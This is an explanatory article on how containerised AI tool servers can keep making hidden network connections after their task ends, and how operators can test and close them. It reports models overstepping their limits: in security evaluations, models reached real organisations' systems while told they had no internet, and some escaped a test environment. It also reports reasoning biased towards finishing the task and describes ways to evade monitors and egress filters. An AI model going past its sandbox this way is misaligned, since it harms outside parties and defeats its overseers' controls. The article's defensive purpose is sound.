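# Detecting hidden outbound connections from AI tool containers after their task has ended

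## AI tools, containers and network permissions

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal by choosing and calling tools. The tools are ordinary programs that do things like download files or query a database. Since many of these programs come from strangers, operators often run them in containers, which isolate them from the rest of the machine. A container may come with a manifest, a short file that describes the tool or its container and can list the network hosts the tool may reach.

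A container's outbound traffic, or egress, does not always match the manifest. Some mismatches appear only after the tool has returned its result, when the agent and its user have moved on to other work and have no particular reason to check the tool again.

### One tool call from start to finish

Many agents find and call their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard. The MCP project reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main development kits when it released a new version of the standard in July (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

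Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) describes a host application, clients and servers. The host is the program the user has open. It coordinates the language model and creates the clients, each of which connects to exactly one server. The servers provide the tools and can run on the user's own machine or elsewhere on the internet. Only a local server runs in a container whose traffic the user can watch.

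Take an agent that has to sort a few hundred customer comments into complaints and praise. A small open model would do the sorting, and one of the connected servers offers a tool, `fetch_model`, that downloads models from Hugging Face, a public repository of models and datasets. The tool is invented, but the messages are the ones that Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) lays down:

1. The client sends the server a `tools/list` request. The server replies with a definition of each tool: a name, a description in plain language and a schema for the arguments.
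2. The language model reads the definitions alongside the user's request and picks `fetch_model`.
3. The client sends a `tools/call` request with the tool's name and its arguments, in this case the name of a model.
4. The server does the work. It connects to the repository, downloads the files and writes them to disk.
5. The server returns a result, here a line of text with the location of the folder, and the client passes it to the language model.

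None of these messages has to include information about network access. The standard's tool definition has fields for the name, the description, the structure of the input and output, and optional notes on behaviour, but no field for destinations. The result contains only what the server puts into it, so an agent that reads "download complete" doesn't learn which hosts the server contacted. Any statement of network access therefore has to come from a separate file.

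The result in step 5 is the task end. An interim result of the type `input_required`, which a server returns when it needs an answer from the user before it can go on, does not count. The task end is only a message, and the process that sent it can keep running. For local servers, Model Context Protocol's *stdio* (2026) has the client launch the server as a subprocess and exchange lines of text with it. To shut the server down, the client closes its input, waits for the process to exit, and kills it if it has not exited within a reasonable time. No rule ties this shutdown to the return of a result, which is reasonable, since the next call may come a second later. The July version also abolished sessions, so a client has no session to close when the job is over.

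### What a container isolates

Docker explains in *Securing Model Context Protocol* (2025) why MCP servers belong in containers. Early users downloaded the servers straight from the internet and ran them directly on their own machines, with secret keys in plain text in the configuration. In *Using Containers to Secure Your MCP Infrastructure*, Oliveira and Fiser (2025) analysed 22,000 MCP code repositories and found that only 5,414, about a quarter, included a Dockerfile, the file of instructions Docker uses to build a container image.

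A container's processes share the host machine's Linux kernel, which gives them a private view of files, processes and the network. The network part of that view is called a network namespace. According to Linux man-pages' *network_namespaces(7)*, each namespace has its own network devices, IP protocol stacks, routing tables, firewall rules and port numbers. A physical network card can belong to only one namespace at a time, so a container with its own new namespace starts with no connection to outside networks.

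Docker connects a container's network namespace to the machine through a pair of linked virtual interfaces. One sits in the container, where it appears as `eth0` with a private address such as 172.17.0.2. The other joins a bridge, a software switch on the machine. Docker's *Bridge network driver* explains that when packets go beyond the machine, it replaces the container's address with its own, a technique known as masquerading, so only the machine's address is visible on the outer network. A company firewall can therefore log a connection without showing which container opened it. To identify the container, someone has to examine traffic at the bridge, inside the namespace or at a proxy.

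By default, Docker blocks connections to a container from outside the machine unless the user publishes a port, but it allows outbound connections. According to Docker's *Networking overview*, a container on the default network has internet access if the machine does, with no further configuration. The sample launch command in Docker's article on MCP sets no network option, so a server started this way can reach whatever the machine can reach. This default is convenient because many tools are useless without a network. A user can turn networking off with a single option. Oliveira and Fiser recommend denying all outbound connections first, then allowing the few endpoints the server needs.

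They also recommend keeping containers short-lived, which is especially relevant to late traffic. The kernel frees a network namespace and destroys its virtual interfaces when the last process inside ends. Until then, the container keeps its network access, even after the tool has returned its result.

### An outbound connection in four steps

When `fetch_model` contacts the repository, it opens an encrypted web connection. Someone who watches the traffic between the container and the outside without the encryption keys can read much of the opening exchange but very little of what follows.

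To connect to `huggingface.co`, the tool looks up the name's numeric address through the Domain Name System (DNS). On a user-defined Docker network, the query goes first to Docker's own DNS server at 127.0.0.11, which forwards outside queries to the machine's usual DNS servers. Traditional DNS is unencrypted, so an observer can read the name and note the time. A lookup does not prove that the tool then connected, and a connection may occur without a visible lookup if the tool kept the address from an earlier query or encrypts its queries.

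The two machines then open a TCP connection by exchanging three short packets, and the observer sees both addresses, the port number and the time. Port 443 is the conventional port for encrypted web traffic. The address alone may not identify the site, because large delivery networks serve many unrelated sites from the same address.

Next, the two sides set up TLS, the encryption layer. They agree on keys, and the server presents a certificate to prove that it is entitled to the hostname. The client's first TLS message normally includes the hostname in readable form, because a server with many sites needs it to pick the right certificate. An observer can therefore often see the hostname even if the DNS query was hidden. A newer extension, Encrypted Client Hello, conceals it when both ends support the extension.

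Once data starts flowing, the observer can still count the bytes, time them and see which way they travel, but cannot read them. From outside, a request for a model file and an upload of the customer comments differ mainly in how much data goes in each direction.

The steps can fail separately, so the type of error helps with diagnosis. According to one reply in *Download via Xet*, a 2026 thread on Hugging Face's user forum, a failed lookup points to DNS, a timeout on port 443 to a firewall or routing, and a certificate error to a company that decrypts its staff's traffic for inspection. Such a company can also read the data if its programs accept the substitute certificate.

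An egress proxy, a program through which all outbound traffic must pass, gives a clearer record. In a June 2025 test, Stacklok's *Who are your MCP servers talking to?* gave a web-fetching server permission to reach one site, then had an AI assistant request pages from that site and from another. For the permitted request, the proxy logged the time, the container's private address, the hostname and port, the remote address, a duration of 449 milliseconds and a size of 10,451 bytes. For the other, it logged the hostname and a refusal. The proxy could log the hostnames because a client must send it the destination before encryption starts. The log holds no page content and does not identify the tool call behind either request, so an investigator would have to work that out from the timestamps. In the standard log format of Squid, the proxy software Stacklok uses by default, the size counts bytes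 delivered to the client and leaves out what the client sent.

### What a manifest grants

The fragment below follows the format in *Network isolation*, part of Stacklok's documentation for ToolHive, a program that runs MCP servers in containers. At first sight, it seems to suit `fetch_model`.

```json
{
  "network": {
    "outbound": {
      "insecure_allow_all": false,
      "allow_host": ["huggingface.co"],
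      "allow_port": [443]
    }
  }
}
```

The declared permission allows the container to open connections only to `huggingface.co` on port 443. It does not include subdomains, but a dot in front of the name would add them. Whether the permission is enforced depends on the software running the container.

ToolHive's *permissions* (2026) lists every field in a February version. The network fields cover hosts, ports, a network mode and a switch that allows everything. The format has no field for duration, so a permission granted for a forty-second download still applies six hours later if the container is still running.

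The profile also has no field for the task. It applies to the container, so if the server inside offers five tools, all five share the permission, during every call and between calls.

An outbound connection is one that the container opens, but data can flow through it both ways, since even a download begins with a request. Hugging Face accepts uploads as well as downloads, so a rule that lets a container download a model would also let it upload a file. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (Errico, Ngiam and Sojan, 2025) cites a real case in which an unofficial server for the email service Postmark silently sent the attackers a blind copy of every email. A manifest that named the email service's host would presumably have permitted this, since a blind copy leaves through the same service as the original.

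### Covert egress

Covert egress is outbound traffic that neither the manifest nor the task disclosed. The term implies nothing about intent, and much covert egress is routine. Hugging Face's *Hub Python Library documentation* notes that the company's command-line program warns users by default when a newer version is available on PyPI, the public index of Python packages, which requires the program to check PyPI. If `fetch_model` runs this program internally, its container may produce covert egress by contacting a host that the manifest does not name, to check for updates the user never asked about. Usage statistics can be collected in a similar way, and Hugging Face's *Environment variables* describes data collection that is on by default and can be turned off with one setting.

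An update check and a small data theft can both look like a brief encrypted connection to an unexpected host, so it makes sense to detect the connection first and investigate its purpose afterwards.

### A download with nothing left to do

`fetch_model` is a convenient running example because little should happen after its task ends. By then the files are on disk and the agent has the folder's location. The agent sorts the comments with the local copy, which needs no network. A late connection, one that opens after the task ends or is still carrying data then, has no obvious purpose and needs an explanation.

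The download itself uses several hosts. The user who began the forum thread was behind a firewall that allowed only `huggingface.co`, and found that downloads were redirected to other domains. The reply, citing Hugging Face's documentation as of July 22, 2026, listed nine hostnames, all on port 443. The main site provides information about the repository and checks permissions, a second service provides instructions for reassembling the file, and storage hosts deliver the data. If the one-host manifest above were strictly enforced, the small configuration files might arrive while the large model file timed out. If it were not enforced, the download would succeed, using connections that the task required but the manifest did not declare.

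"Undeclared", "late" and "covert" therefore pick out different connections from the same container:

| Connection | Undeclared? | Late? | Covert? |
|---|---|---|---|
| To `huggingface.co`, during the download | No | No | No |
| To a storage host, during the download | Yes | No | No, the task accounts for it |
| To PyPI for an update check, during the download | Yes | No | Yes |
| To `huggingface.co`, ten minutes after the result | No | Yes | No, the manifest names the host |
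| To an unfamiliar host, ten minutes after the result | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The task no longer needs the late connection to `huggingface.co`, but the manifest still permits it, so an allowlist built from that manifest would not block it.

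## How the declared permission can differ from the rule in force

A host list in a manifest does not block any connections until a program turns it into a rule for the container's traffic. ToolHive, GitHub's agentic workflows and Obot do this in different ways. ToolHive works on a single machine, GitHub's agentic workflows run agents on GitHub's service for automated jobs, and Obot hosts MCP servers on Kubernetes, a system for running containers across many machines.

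### ToolHive: one way out of the container

According to Stacklok, when a user starts a server, ToolHive applies the first permission profile it finds in this order: a profile the user passes on the command line, the server's default profile in the ToolHive registry, or a built-in profile called `network`, which permits web traffic to any outside host. It does not look for a profile in the tool's code repository. If `fetch_model` came with the one-host profile shown earlier and the user forgot to pass it, the server could start with isolation switched on and still be able to reach any host on the web.

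ToolHive then creates an internal network with no route to the outside and attaches the server's container only to that network. Two helper containers, an egress proxy and a DNS server, connect to both the internal network and an external one. ToolHive also sets environment variables such as `HTTPS_PROXY` in the server's container to the proxy's address. Most web libraries read these variables and send their requests to the proxy, which checks each request's host and port against the profile and forwards or refuses it.

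A program can ignore the proxy variables and try to connect directly. The attempt will fail because the container's network has no exit except the proxy, but it won't appear in the proxy's log. Detecting these attempts requires monitoring from inside the container's network or from the kernel.

The rule in force also depends on the version. Isolation became the default in version 0.30.1. Before that, the user had to turn it on with a flag, as Stacklok did in the June 2025 test. On an older installation without the flag, the same profile restricts no traffic.

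Even with isolation on, the rule in force doesn't exactly match the profile. If the profile allows everything, the proxy still blocks connections to the machine that hosts the container. A separate flag removes that block and lets the container reach the host on any port, regardless of which ports the profile lists.

### GitHub's agentic workflows: a compiled list

In an agentic workflow, a language model does repository chores such as correcting documentation. Whoever writes the workflow lists the permitted domains in its file, by name or by group (`python`, for instance, covers PyPI and related hosts), and a compiler turns the file into an ordinary automated job. If the file omits the list, the default described in GitHub's *Network Permissions* covers basic infrastructure such as certificates, Ubuntu and common package mirrors.

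GitHub's *Agentic Workflow Firewall* describes how the list is enforced when the job runs. Rules inside the agent's container redirect all web traffic to a Squid proxy, which checks the domain. Rules on the host machine drop outbound traffic that takes another route. According to GitHub's *Security Architecture*, the redirection applies even to programs configured to skip the proxy. GitHub Next, the company's research group, explains that if Squid crashes, the host's rules block the traffic, which cuts the agent off from the network.

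The same line can mean different things in different products. In a GitHub workflow, `huggingface.co` covers every subdomain, while in ToolHive it covers only that exact host, so copying a host list from one to the other changes what it permits. GitHub's *Network Configuration Guide* says an agent can still communicate with its language model under `network: {}`, although *Network Permissions* describes that setting as denying all network access.

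GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) describes an agent running in a container behind the firewall, while a gateway in a separate container launches the MCP servers and holds their credentials. The article does not specify whether the agent's domain list also applies to those servers. If the list doesn't apply to them, it would have no effect on a tool like `fetch_model`.

*docs*, an undated change to the project's documentation and code by Zhou, Syme and de Halleux, describes a design that does cover tools, although the gateway may have replaced it since. Each containerised server gets its own domain list, Squid proxy and Docker network, and firewall rules let the server reach only the proxy. If someone attaches a list to a remote server, or to a local one outside a container, the compiler stops with an error. This is a good feature because they learn immediately that nothing would have enforced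 the list.

### Obot: a list that passes through three systems

Obot's *MCP Server Egress Control* describes a longer chain. An administrator enters the permitted domains in a server's configuration, and Obot writes them into a policy object. A controller watches for these objects and translates each one into a policy for Aviatrix, a commercial firewall and the only one Obot supports so far. Aviatrix permits traffic to the listed domains on port 443 and denies other outside traffic.

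If the controller is missing or fails, the domains can presumably stay in Obot's configuration with no firewall rule enforcing them. Obot's instructions for checking the setup cover this case by having the administrator confirm that the controller is running and that the firewall policy exists. They do not include trying to reach a forbidden site.

By default, Obot lets a server with no domains on its list contact any destination, though administrators can reverse this with one setting. Obot announced that the feature "blocks everything else by default", but under the default setting that is true only for a server with at least one domain listed. In ToolHive, by contrast, an empty host list blocks all outside access.

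| | ToolHive | GitHub agentic workflows | Obot |
|---|---|---|---|
| What applies the rule | Proxy, on a network with no other exit | Proxy plus firewall rules | External firewall |
| Access if nobody declares anything | Registry default, or else all web traffic | Basic infrastructure | Everything |
| Access with an empty declaration | None | The language model only | Everything, unless the administrator chooses to deny |
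| Does `huggingface.co` include subdomains? | No | Yes | Only with a wildcard |
| Whose traffic | The MCP server's | The agent's; unclear for MCP servers | The MCP server's |

### Where the rule falls short

Sometimes no rule enforces a declared permission. If a user disables the firewall in a GitHub workflow, the agent can contact any host, though the domain list still determines which links GitHub removes from text. Someone who read only the domain list would not know that the firewall was off. GitHub's Copilot agent also has a firewall, but GitHub says it covers only processes that the agent starts through its command shell, which excludes MCP servers.

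MCP has a declaration that nothing enforces. A tool definition can include optional notes on behaviour, called annotations. One of these, `openWorldHint`, indicates whether the tool deals with an open-ended set of outside entities, as a web search does, or a closed set, as a memory store does. The value is either true or false, so it can't list hostnames. The server sets this value for its own tools, and under the standard, clients should not trust annotations unless they trust the server. A server could set the hint to false for `fetch_model`, and the tool could still download from the internet.

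A container may have open network access by default even when its users expect it to be closed. One example is Apple's `container` program, which runs Linux containers on Macs. theorydelta's *Apple container's default runtime leaves network fully open* (2026) describes a test of version 0.12.3, in which testers ran probes from inside a container and used a small web server on the host machine to record any connections that arrived. With the default settings, the container reached both the host and the open internet. It still did when the testers removed all of its Linux capabilities, the special privileges that a process can hold, because ordinary TCP connections need none. Only the option `--network none` stopped the traffic. The test covered one machine, and the default may change because the program had not reached version 1.0. Docker's newer sandbox product instead starts with what Docker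 calls a deny-by-default policy.

The `none` option also cuts an agent off from its language model if the model runs elsewhere. The testers therefore suggest leaving the agent's container connected and running tools in separate containers without a network, which adds two to eight seconds each time a tool container starts. This setup would suit a tool that sorts comments with a local model, but not `fetch_model`.

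A proxy that handles only web traffic gives users a reason to switch it off. ToolHive's proxy accepts only HTTP and HTTPS, so a tool that needs a direct database connection fails behind it. Stacklok advises users of such tools to choose "No isolation" or host networking. Either choice removes the filter from all the tool's traffic, including web requests that the profile could have restricted.

A container that cannot open any outside connection may still be able to send small amounts of data through DNS, because a lookup carries a name to an outside server and the name can contain information. Docker had a flaw of this kind, CVE-2024-29018, which its developers have since fixed. Containers on a network marked as internal were supposed to have no contact with the outside, but Docker's own DNS server could forward their lookups. GitHub's firewall allows some lookups deliberately. Its published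 rules drop everything that does not go through the proxy, except lookups to two specified DNS servers.

A filter may also approve a connection based on a hostname that differs from the real destination. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, acknowledges in its guidance on running agents securely that its sandbox proxy has this limit. By default, the proxy checks the hostname the program supplies and does not look inside the encrypted connection, so a program may be able to reach a host outside the allowlist. The remedy is a proxy that decrypts the traffic. GitHub's firewall offers decryption as an option, but the proxy can then read everything. Even a correct destination check may not stop data from leaving through an approved server. Smalley (2026), in *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape*, reported a certificate-handling flaw in Vercel Sandbox, a tool for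 running code in isolation, that could allow this and had no fix at the time.

Some settings fail without any message. In InsiderLLM's *Stop Your Local Agent Calling Out*, published in November 2026, Mark Bartlett tried several ways of cutting off an agent's network access on Ubuntu. One used systemd, the service manager on most Linux machines, which has options for denying a service network access. When a user started a service without administrator rights, these options appeared to cut off the network but let all traffic through. By contrast, if a user asks ToolHive for host networking, which is incompatible with isolation, it drops the isolation but logs a warning. If the user has also explicitly asked for isolation, ToolHive does not start the server.

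### Models that were told they had no internet

*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Anthropic discovered in July 2026 that some of its test environments had been open to the internet. Irregular, an outside company, had built the environments for capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional target and retrieve hidden text. Anthropic told the models in its prompt that they were in a simulation and had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left machines in the exercise connected. Some models gained access to the systems of real organisations. Anthropic attributes the misconfiguration to a misunderstanding between the two companies.

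The prompt was like a manifest that no rule enforced. Its writers believed it described the network accurately, but nobody had checked. CyberScoop reported that Irregular acknowledged providing the access unintentionally, and that OpenAI's models had also been involved in such incidents.

On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment through a previously unknown vulnerability. Two days later, Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations and began searching its own records for runs in which Claude had reached the internet. It reviewed 141,006 runs and found three incidents, involving six runs, that no alarm had brought to its attention. Anthropic was initially able to contact two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

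The review relied on an AI agent to search the transcripts, and Anthropic reported in September that the search had missed a set from runs that also had internet access. Staff found them in August while gathering material for METR, an independent evaluation organisation that was to investigate. They contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, so at least one environment had been open for about six months before anyone noticed the problem. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, such as public addresses, and a Claude model reviewed those. This search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

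The models had plenty of evidence about the network from inside it, but they judged that evidence poorly. One internal research model used about 50,000 tokens (words or parts of words) of reasoning and ran experiments to work out whether the internet it could reach was real. It saw genuine security certificates, but it also found that a well-known public storage location was missing and that some replies came back implausibly fast. It concluded that it was inside a sealed replica of the whole internet. Much later, it recognised a real company's name and stopped.

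Anthropic's investigators showed each piece of that evidence separately to another copy of the same model, which judged that 66% of it pointed to the real internet. The original model had labelled only 31% that way in its reasoning. When the investigators replayed the deliberation, the model reached the wrong conclusion 75% of the time. Claude Mythos 5, the model in another incident, ran no systematic test. Separate copies judged that 79% of its tool outputs probably came from real systems, but in the original run the model had clearly labelled the evidence as real in only three cases, about 1% of its actions.

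In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. By September, it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards continuing the task. Both explanations can be right, and either one means that a model can't be relied on to judge whether it is isolated. A model that has been told there is no internet can mistake a successful connection for part of a simulation. Anthropic also tested monitors that read a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness, but these would have missed what Mythos 5 did because they treated its claim to be in a simulation as true. A connection log at the edge of the environment would have recorded the outside addresses regardless of what the model believed.

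A check from inside can also test the wrong route. The research model reached the internet through the target machines in the exercise, so a test of only the direct route from the model's own machine might have found nothing wrong.

In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), Anthropic admits that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It now asks its partners to verify the isolation before every evaluation and to monitor network activity during it. It also wants prompts to state the boundary as an instruction, "You should not access the internet", instead of a claim about the environment. An instruction still makes sense if the configuration is wrong.

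### Testing the rule in force

The operator can check most of this in a minute, by trying one permitted destination, one forbidden destination and one name lookup from inside the container. For `fetch_model` with its one-host profile, the test could look like this:

```sh
curl --max-time 10 https://huggingface.co   # permitted
curl --max-time 10 https://example.com      # forbidden
getent hosts example.org                    # name lookup only
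```

The first command should succeed and the second should fail. If both succeed, the rule is not in force, whatever the manifest contains. If both fail, the result is inconclusive, since the network may be down or the program may have ignored the proxy settings. Stacklok suggests briefly running the server with the profile that permits all web traffic. If the connection then works, the permissions were blocking it.

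A failed request also needs checking, because the forbidden site may have been offline. Under GitHub's firewall, a blocked request times out, which looks much like an offline site. A refusal for that host in the proxy's log confirms that the request was blocked. Better still, the tester can use a forbidden destination they control and check whether anything arrives, as the testers of Apple's `container` did. The tester can also repeat the forbidden request with the proxy settings removed. If it gets through, the proxy is optional, and any program can avoid it by connecting directly.

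A DNS lookup that returns an address suggests that queries can leave the container, unless the DNS server had the answer stored. Web access may still work when the lookup gets no reply, because a proxy like ToolHive's looks up the destination itself.

A pass applies only to the container, destinations and protocols that the tester tried. If the container can reach other machines, as the research model could, those machines need the same test. The operator should also repeat the test after any change to the profile, the launch options or the software version. The test checks only new connections, so it can miss one that was already open and stayed open after the change.

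## Why a tool that fetched a model or dataset can connect again later

Testing the current rule shows which destinations a container can reach, but not when it will contact them. There are several ordinary reasons a tool like `fetch_model` can connect again after it has returned its result. Most come from how processes and libraries work, and the tool's author may not know about them.

### The call, the process and the container

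A call to `fetch_model` begins with the client's request and ends with the result, perhaps forty seconds later. The process that answers it may have started in the morning, when the user opened the host application, and may run until the evening. The container lasts at least as long as the process. A manifest usually has one network permission that covers the call, the process and the container, although the tool needs the network only during the call.

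Over stdio, one server process handles many requests. The Model Context Protocol recommends, but does not require, that the server exit promptly when the client closes its input. If the process exits unexpectedly, the client should restart it. So if an operator kills a server to stop odd traffic, the client may start a new copy a moment later that has the same network access and repeats whatever the first copy did at startup.

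When the server runs in Docker, the subprocess that the client launches is usually the `docker run` command, and the server runs separately inside the container. The command passes most signals on to the server, but a forced kill ends the command before it can pass anything on. A client that force-kills the command can therefore leave the container running.

A background thread can keep working within the process, alongside the code that answers calls. *Module telemetry_queue*, which documents part of one MCP server, describes a typical design. Each tool call adds a usage event to a queue without waiting, and a background task posts the events to a cloud server. Many of these posts presumably come after the result, since the queue is meant to avoid delaying the call. The same software's short-lived shell commands can't leave a queue behind when they exit, so they send their events immediately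 and wait at most 300 milliseconds.

NVIDIA documents a library that sends a telemetry heartbeat, a message repeated at regular intervals, from a loop that runs "forever in a daemon thread". A daemon thread doesn't keep its process alive, so "forever" means until the process exits. That might be a few minutes in a script that runs once, but an MCP server could keep sending heartbeats for days after the only call that used the library.

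A tool can also start a second program and return before that program finishes. On Linux, a child process does not automatically end when its parent does, so the second program can keep running in the same container with the same network access. However, when the container's first process exits, the kernel kills every other process in the container. If the MCP server is the first process, the programs it started end with it. If the first process is another program that is still running, they can keep running after the server exits.

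### When a call has no clear end

The end of a call is harder to identify if the server uses the extension for slow jobs described in Model Context Protocol's *Tasks*. If the client states in its request that it supports the extension, the server can reply with a task ID and the status `working` instead of a result. The client then checks the status every few seconds until it becomes `completed`, `failed` or `cancelled`. The `completed` reply also contains the final result, so the task ends with that reply.

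The server determines, for each request, whether to return a result or a task ID. `fetch_model` might return a result directly for a small model and a task ID for a large one. Monitoring software that mistook the ID for the result would classify nearly the whole download as late. Unless the client has subscribed to notifications, even software that supports the extension has a few seconds of uncertainty about when the work finished, because the client receives that status only when it next polls the server. Model Context Protocol has kept this feature outside the core standard since the July release, so an operator has to check whether a particular client and server use it.

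Cancellation makes the end of a task harder to identify. The server must acknowledge a request to cancel, but it is "not obligated to actually stop the work". The client may delete its record of the task immediately and need not ask about it again. If a user cancels a 40-gigabyte download, `fetch_model` can finish it without breaking the standard, while the client shows no sign of a running job. There may never be a final result, so the operator has to choose another moment as the task end, and the acknowledgement seems the natural choice.

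Each of these tasks has a time limit, which the server can change along the way or set to unlimited. After the limit expires, the server may mark the task as failed and delete its record, but the extension doesn't require the download itself to stop.

### What Hugging Face's libraries do after a download

Suppose `fetch_model` uses Hugging Face's Python libraries, and a second tool on the same server loads the model and sorts the comments. Sorting the comments doesn't need the network, but loading the model may still use it.

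If the code asks for the model by its name on the Hugging Face Hub, the download function checks for a newer version. According to Hugging Face, it does this even when the latest version is already in the local cache. The request identifies the model's repository and the file. If the user has logged in, it also carries their access token by default, even for a public model that doesn't require one.

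A firewall can block this check without anyone noticing. If the Hub doesn't reply within ten seconds, the library uses the cached file, so the user sees a short delay but no error.

Setting `HF_HUB_OFFLINE=1` stops all the library's requests to the Hub, including the original download. The library reads this setting when it is first loaded, so an operator can't turn it on in a running server once the files have arrived. The tool's author can do better by passing `local_files_only=True` when loading the model, or by pinning the revision, which means requesting one exact commit of the repository. A commit never changes, so the library doesn't need to check the Hub for a file that is already in the cache.

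Telemetry can also arrive late because Hugging Face's shared code queues it for a daemon thread to send. Hugging Face's *Usage Stats Collection* says that one of the company's libraries reports details such as the model's architecture, the GPU's name and a rough count of parallel processes when someone uses it, but no file paths, dataset names or model identifiers. The server also receives the sender's IP address. Setting either `HF_HUB_DISABLE_TELEMETRY=1` or the more general `DO_NOT_TRACK=1` turns telemetry off across the company's Python libraries.

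The library described in *Usage Stats Collection* also sends nothing in offline mode or when the `CI` variable marks the environment as an automated test system. A tester who runs a tool in such a system may see no telemetry, even though the tool sends it in ordinary use.

A later load can also start a new download, for instance if the repository has changed or the first download skipped a file. Like the first, it involves several hosts, and its route depends on the client. For a file in Xet, Hugging Face's current storage system, `huggingface.co` replies with a file identifier and a redirect, according to *Getting a File ID from the Hugging Face Hub*. An older client follows the redirect and receives the whole file from another host. A newer client instead uses the identifier to fetch the file in chunks, with up to 16 simultaneous requests per file by default.

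An unfamiliar storage host is weak evidence of wrongdoing, because the hosts on these routes change. In July 2025, Hugging Face's *Migrating the Hub from Git LFS to Xet* (2025) gave `cas-bridge.xethub.hf.co` as its example of a redirect's destination. A year later, according to the reply in *Download via Xet*, Hugging Face removed that name from its list for firewalls as a legacy host. The reply also mentions a report that different networks received different chunk hosts. Switching off the newer client with `HF_HUB_DISABLE_XET=1` doesn't guarantee that a download stays on one host, and in at least one reported case the older route led to the same delivery host.

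A tool that streams data normally makes connections after it has returned its result. `hf-mount`, described in Hugging Face's *Downloading datasets*, makes a dataset on the Hub appear as a local folder. A tool could mount a dataset and return "dataset ready" within seconds, with almost none of the data downloaded. When a program later reads part of a file, `hf-mount` fetches those bytes. Similarly, the `streaming=True` option in Hugging Face's `datasets` library fetches records as the program works through them.

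The requests can show the storage service which parts of the data a program reads, and when. Blocking them would break the work, so to avoid late connections here, the tool has to download the full dataset before returning the result.

A model repository can also contain Python code that runs when a program loads the model. Transformers, Hugging Face's main library for using models, runs this code only if the caller sets `trust_remote_code=True`. The weights may carry a similar risk because PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning framework, traditionally stores them in the pickle format, which Hugging Face's *Loading models* describes as insecure. Opening a pickle file can run code hidden in it, though recent versions of PyTorch restrict this by default. The safetensors format holds only data, and Transformers uses it when a repository offers it.

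Code that runs at load time has the container's network access and can read whatever the process can read, which in the running example includes the customer comments. Offline mode doesn't stop this code from opening connections, because the setting covers only the library's own requests. The useful precautions are to leave `trust_remote_code` off, require safetensors, and pin the revision so that the code can't change between loads.

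Even the safer format, safetensors, has caused extra traffic. *Make using safetensors files automated*, an older change to Transformers, covered cases where a user asked for safetensors and the repository had none. The library would look for a converted copy that someone had already submitted and, if it found none, contact an online conversion service and wait. The current version may behave differently, but a cautious user could have seen a connection to a service that their manifest did not name.

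An operator who does the sorting in a separate process, started after the download, can turn off most of the routine traffic:

```sh
export HF_HUB_OFFLINE=1               # no library requests to the Hub
export HF_HUB_DISABLE_TELEMETRY=1     # no usage statistics
export HF_HUB_DISABLE_UPDATE_CHECK=1  # no update notice from the hf command
```

These settings work only with software that respects them, so they don't replace a network rule.

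### Why the permission is still there

The tool's permission to connect usually outlasts the download. Firewalls and proxies don't normally receive the MCP message that ends the task, so their rules don't change when it is sent.

In Kubernetes, an operator can easily make a mistake when narrowing the permission afterwards. Kubernetes' *Network Policies* explains that a policy applies to a pod, a group of one or more containers that share a network address, and covers every container in it. Policies can only allow traffic, and their permissions add up. If one policy allows the download hosts and the operator later adds a stricter one, the pod can still reach those hosts. The operator has to edit or delete the first policy. If that is the pod's only egress policy, deleting it lets the pod connect to anything.

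Download permissions can also be broad. Cloudera's *Allowlist of URLs for Model Hub in air-gapped installations* lists the hosts a company must permit for one product that fetches models. The list includes an NVIDIA telemetry host and every subdomain of `cloudfront.net`, the domain of a delivery network that Amazon rents to all kinds of customers. A container with these permissions could reach many sites unrelated to models.

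Uploads and downloads on the Hub also share much of the same infrastructure. Hugging Face says that both pass through Xet with a current client. The company has since added storage buckets, which programs can overwrite freely, and suggests them for uses such as storing agents' traces and memory. An agent that saves its notes in a bucket could therefore contact the same service as a program that steals the customer comments.

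One user raised the problem in *Confirming GET-only Requests to huggingface.co for Firewall Whitelisting*, a 2025 thread on Hugging Face's forum. Their company wanted to permit only downloads, but its firewall couldn't filter web requests by method, which is normally GET for fetching something and POST for submitting it. The user asked for official confirmation that the traffic would consist only of GET requests. Even if the official library sends only GET requests during a download, a rule that permits the host also lets other code in the container send POST requests to it. A proxy that decrypts the traffic could block uploads, but a GET request can still carry a little information in its address.

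Setting `HF_HUB_DISABLE_IMPLICIT_TOKEN=1` keeps the access token out of ordinary reads, but the library still sends it for operations that write to the Hub. Giving the tool a read-only token would stop it from uploading to the user's account, but would not stop malicious code that includes a token for someone else's account. A filter that checks only hostnames can't distinguish the two accounts, because the token is sent inside the encrypted connection.

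### Why a new rule may not cut an open connection

A tool may still be able to reach `huggingface.co` even if the operator removes it from the allowlist as soon as `fetch_model` returns. Web libraries often keep a connection open after a request so that they can reuse it. A later request can travel over that connection without a new DNS lookup or TCP handshake, so the changed rule may never apply to it.

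On Linux, the reason is usually connection tracking. The kernel keeps a table of current connections, and many firewalls accept any packet that belongs to a connection already in the table. Only the first packet of a new connection has to pass the remaining rules. This is efficient and lets replies through without separate rules, but withdrawing a permission may then affect only new connections. Under the kernel's default settings, an idle TCP connection can stay in the table for five days.

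The operator can delete the container's entries from the table, which forces the next packet through the current rules. Other systems differ in whether they do something equivalent. The Kubernetes documentation describes the effect of a policy change on an existing connection as "implementation defined". The effect depends on the network plugin, the software that enforces the policies, so two clusters with the same policies can behave differently. The documentation also advises users not to make changes that might affect existing connections, which conflicts with the aim of an operator who wants to cut one off.

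Some developers want a policy change to cut connections that are already open. In a 2025 discussion of a Kubernetes project's code, the developer aojea wrote that "we want to break existing connections" and that the method would apparently have to be invasive.

A container can also open a connection before a network policy takes effect. A pod created shortly after a new policy may run unprotected until the network plugin has processed the policy, and the Kubernetes API doesn't show when that happens. If the plugin doesn't apply new policies to existing connections, one opened during this gap could continue after the policy takes effect.

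An egress proxy that can't read encrypted traffic checks the destination only when a connection begins. If its destination list changes later, connections that are already open can continue unless the proxy closes them.

Stopping the container is the most dependable way to end the access. `fetch_model` could run in a container that exists only for the download and saves the files to a folder shared with the sorting tool's container, which needs no network access. The call, the process and the network permission would then end at about the same time.

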